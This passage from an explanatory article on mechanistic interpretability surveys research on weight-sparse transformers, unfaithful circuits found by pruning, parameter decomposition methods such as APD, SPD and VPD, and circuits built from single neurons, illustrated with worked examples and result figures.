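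The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. If the weights into a ReLU neuron and its offset are multiplied by 10, and the weights out of it are divided by 10, the network computes the same function. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Rotating the coordinates of this vector and adjusting the weights to match can leave the model's outputs unchanged. A neuron that read one coordinate with weights (1, 0) might then read two, with weights (0.71, 0.71). A network could therefore have few connections between the right directions even if none of its weights is 0.

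Deleting small weights after training does not seem to solve the problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that this pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but its circuits larger. Circuits contained 7.3% of the attention heads and neurons in the original model, and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models.

### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0. They kept all the weights at first, then lowered the fraction they kept during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A weight set to 0 could become nonzero again, because each step still updated every weight. They also kept at least four weights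 for each neuron and let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero.

They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. A circuit's nodes are neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. It learned which nodes to keep and fixed the others at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes from the model, performance on the task fell severely.

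One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron is active on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The first signal works somewhat like a select line, and the second like the data it lets through. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

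This would be much harder for a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence than good performance on the inputs used to find the circuit.

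The nesting signal also differs from a digital hardware signal because its strength matters as well as whether it is on. Sparse wiring reduces the grouping problem but does not remove it, since some concepts are still spread over a few nodes that also do other work. For the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues sometimes merged nodes that seemed redundant into one, which they warn can hide superposition.

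Sparse weights also make models less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to 0 gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes both the extra computation and the limit on size as open problems.

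*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined weights one by one and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits how many neurons can be active at once. This also produced neurons with clear meanings and compact circuits, so neither requires sparse weights.

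Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote after a string that had opened with a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. These tests suggest that some signals in the two models correspond, but they do not show that the dense model has the same connections.

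### Circuits that pruning creates

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeats the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. The author also tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning should not have found a circuit for this task, but it found one of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "she" or "he" had about 10 nodes.

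Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in one circuit. In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names in a sentence. The author pruned the model on sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also worked. Many of the resulting circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

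Pruning can create such circuits because it can remove nodes that cancel each other. Suppose five nodes contribute the following amounts to an answer:

6 − 4 + 3 − 5 + 2 = 2.

Removing any one of the first four nodes would change the result by at least 3. But removing all four leaves a result of 2, so the last node alone appears to explain the answer.

The author blames the pruning method and does not reject sparse training. The objection also applies less directly to the original circuits, because the author set removed nodes to 0 instead of their averages. The author suspects that averages would have been more faithful. A reply to the post proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary may restore any of the removed nodes. In the example, restoring only the node that contributes −5 would change the answer from 2 to −3 and expose the false circuit. Researchers who decompose weights already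 use this kind of test.

### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for structure in the weights of a finished network. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the weights as a sum of components, each of which can involve any number of weights in any layer. The earlier example with three features in two neurons shows the idea. Its three directions are the columns of a matrix, which splits into

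```
( 1  -0.5   -0.5 )   ( 1  0  0 )   ( 0  -0.5   0 )   ( 0  0  -0.5  )
( 0   0.87  -0.87) = ( 0  0  0 ) + ( 0   0.87  0 ) + ( 0  0  -0.87 )
```

If only the first feature is active, the network needs only the first component. Components can overlap, since a weight can be the sum of values from several components.

APD trains the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of all components.
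- Minimality is the difference between the network's output and the output with only the k most important components for that input. APD estimates importance from gradients.
- Simplicity penalizes components whose matrices have a high rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction, so it is the simplest possible connection.

APD stores a full copy of the network for each component, and its results depend heavily on k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore introduced SPD, which splits each matrix into subcomponents of rank one. For every input, a small network predicts how important each subcomponent is, with a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

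m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. SPD keeps the faithfulness loss. It adds one loss for changes in the output when all layers have random masks, a second for masks in one layer at a time, and a third that pushes the values of g toward 0. A subcomponent thus counts as unneeded only if the output survives many different partial removals, which makes cancellation less likely to go unnoticed.

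Both teams tested their methods on the toy models of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, where each correct component is one column of the weight matrix. They measured how well the directions matched and how long the recovered columns were compared with the true ones:

| Model | Method | Similarity of directions | Relative length |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
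| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

In another test, the SPD researchers inserted a layer that passes its two inputs through unchanged. A method that looks for sparse activity could keep splitting this layer into more specific features. SPD found only two subcomponents, because its subcomponents must add up to the original weights. It rated both as necessary on nearly every input, so they belong together as one component of rank two.

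A harder model computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons and each neuron served several functions. SPD correctly split the neurons' incoming weights into one subcomponent per function. The researchers had not been sure of the right split for the outgoing weights, even in this small network. APD had found about 100 components there, roughly one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and so formed a single component. The researchers think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to its choice of k. SPD could also produce about 100 pieces if the penalty on g was too high, but the output then became much less accurate.

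### From toy models to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding matrices. Their version, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the masks that damage the output most.

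It also adds a penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often. Suppose two unrelated computations each occur on 1,000 inputs, and a single rank-one matrix could perform both. The earlier penalty on g would be the same whether or not SPD merged them. The new penalty grows with N log₂(1 + N), where N is the number of inputs that need the subcomponent. The total is about 19,900 for two separate subcomponents and 21,900 for a merged one, so separating them is better. The researchers still saw signs of wrong mergers in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing for positive inputs and something unrelated for negative ones.

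The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Keeping only those with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached the same loss after about 12% of its training, so these subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

The adversarial test gave mixed results. With 20 steps of search, the adversary changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. The change rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider complete robustness desirable. One possible reason, given in the reply that proposed the test, is that an unrestricted adversary can break even a correct explanation by exploiting random noise. This makes it hard to say how much robustness is enough, and there is no equivalence check to settle the question,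 as there is for a circuit.

When each method used its usual training objective, VPD gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active elements. With matched objectives, VPD had no clear advantage, although it was less sensitive to the choice of objective. Its subcomponents also covered attention layers, where many spanned several heads. The researchers developed a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components but rarely used it, because most subcomponents already made sense on their own. Their manual edits to the weights changed how the model predicts emotions, as expected.

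Recovering every component of a larger model would require vast amounts of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore recover only the components for chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large component. This is like studying one module of a chip and treating the rest as a black box.

### Circuits of single neurons

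Both approaches assume that the neurons of an ordinary model are poor units of analysis. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated neurons because they compared SAE latents with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after a second weight matrix has mixed the neurons. They used the neurons themselves, which are special coordinates because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

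They compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The parents", which "are" can continue but "is" cannot. For each sentence, they estimated how much every neuron or latent contributed to the difference between the logits of the two verbs, and built circuits from those with the highest scores. They measured faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference for the whole model M, for the circuit C with everything else at its average, or with all elements at their averages (∅). A perfect circuit scores 1. They also checked that removing the circuit from the model brings this score close to 0.

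Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With the usual method of estimating contributions, which averages gradients over several intermediate points, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. This difference disappeared when the researchers switched to a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each input. Circuits of about 200 neurons then achieved nearly perfect scores.

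The connections were much less sparse. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. That averages at least 100 incoming edges per neuron, whereas the gates in the 4-bit selector have one or two inputs each.

For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activity of five of these groups changed the model's top answer. This is good evidence that the groups matter, but we can infer little from it about the 234 neurons left out.

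The person whose reply proposed the adversarial test also suspected that cancellation affects these circuits, but had not checked. The risk is probably smaller than for the pruned circuits, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated contributions instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answer. Even so, the effects of many removed neurons could cancel out by chance on such a simple task, so an adversarial test would be useful.

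*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides independent support for using neurons. Across 13 transcoders, a substantial fraction of the active latents in late layers closely matched a single neuron in both input and output weights. Only these latents corresponded reliably to something in the original layer. The others varied more between training runs and stayed closer to their random starting values. Some of the apparent structure in a transcoder may therefore come from its training. However, the model also uses structure that single neurons do not capture, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call for better methods to find it.

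### Permanent wires and temporary connections

A zero weight removes a connection for every input, just as a missing wire does in a netlist. A common-support test could therefore distinguish neurons in a weight-sparse model, but only over a short distance. If every element reads from four others, tracing back six steps can reach 4⁶, or 4,096, elements. This is twice the number of coordinates in the residual stream of most of Gao and colleagues' models, so the supports would soon become nearly identical again. Flip-flops stop the trace on a chip, but a transformer has no such boundary between its layers. The quotation-mark circuit shows that training can produce something close to a small netlist, but most of the evidence comes from simple tasks in small models.

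Parameter decomposition tries to find permanent connections in a model that wasn't trained to have them. Each rank-one subcomponent connects the same two directions on every input, much like a wire, although its importance varies between inputs. In the toy models, SPD found nearly all the expected connections. The language model's 10,000 subcomponents are a promising but incomplete wiring diagram. Using only the needed ones reduces accuracy, and a strong adversary can still break the reconstruction.

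The circuits made of single neurons show that a dense model can have useful units without sparse connections. A list of 200 neurons is short enough to study, but the edges between them, like those in an attribution graph, hold only for particular inputs.
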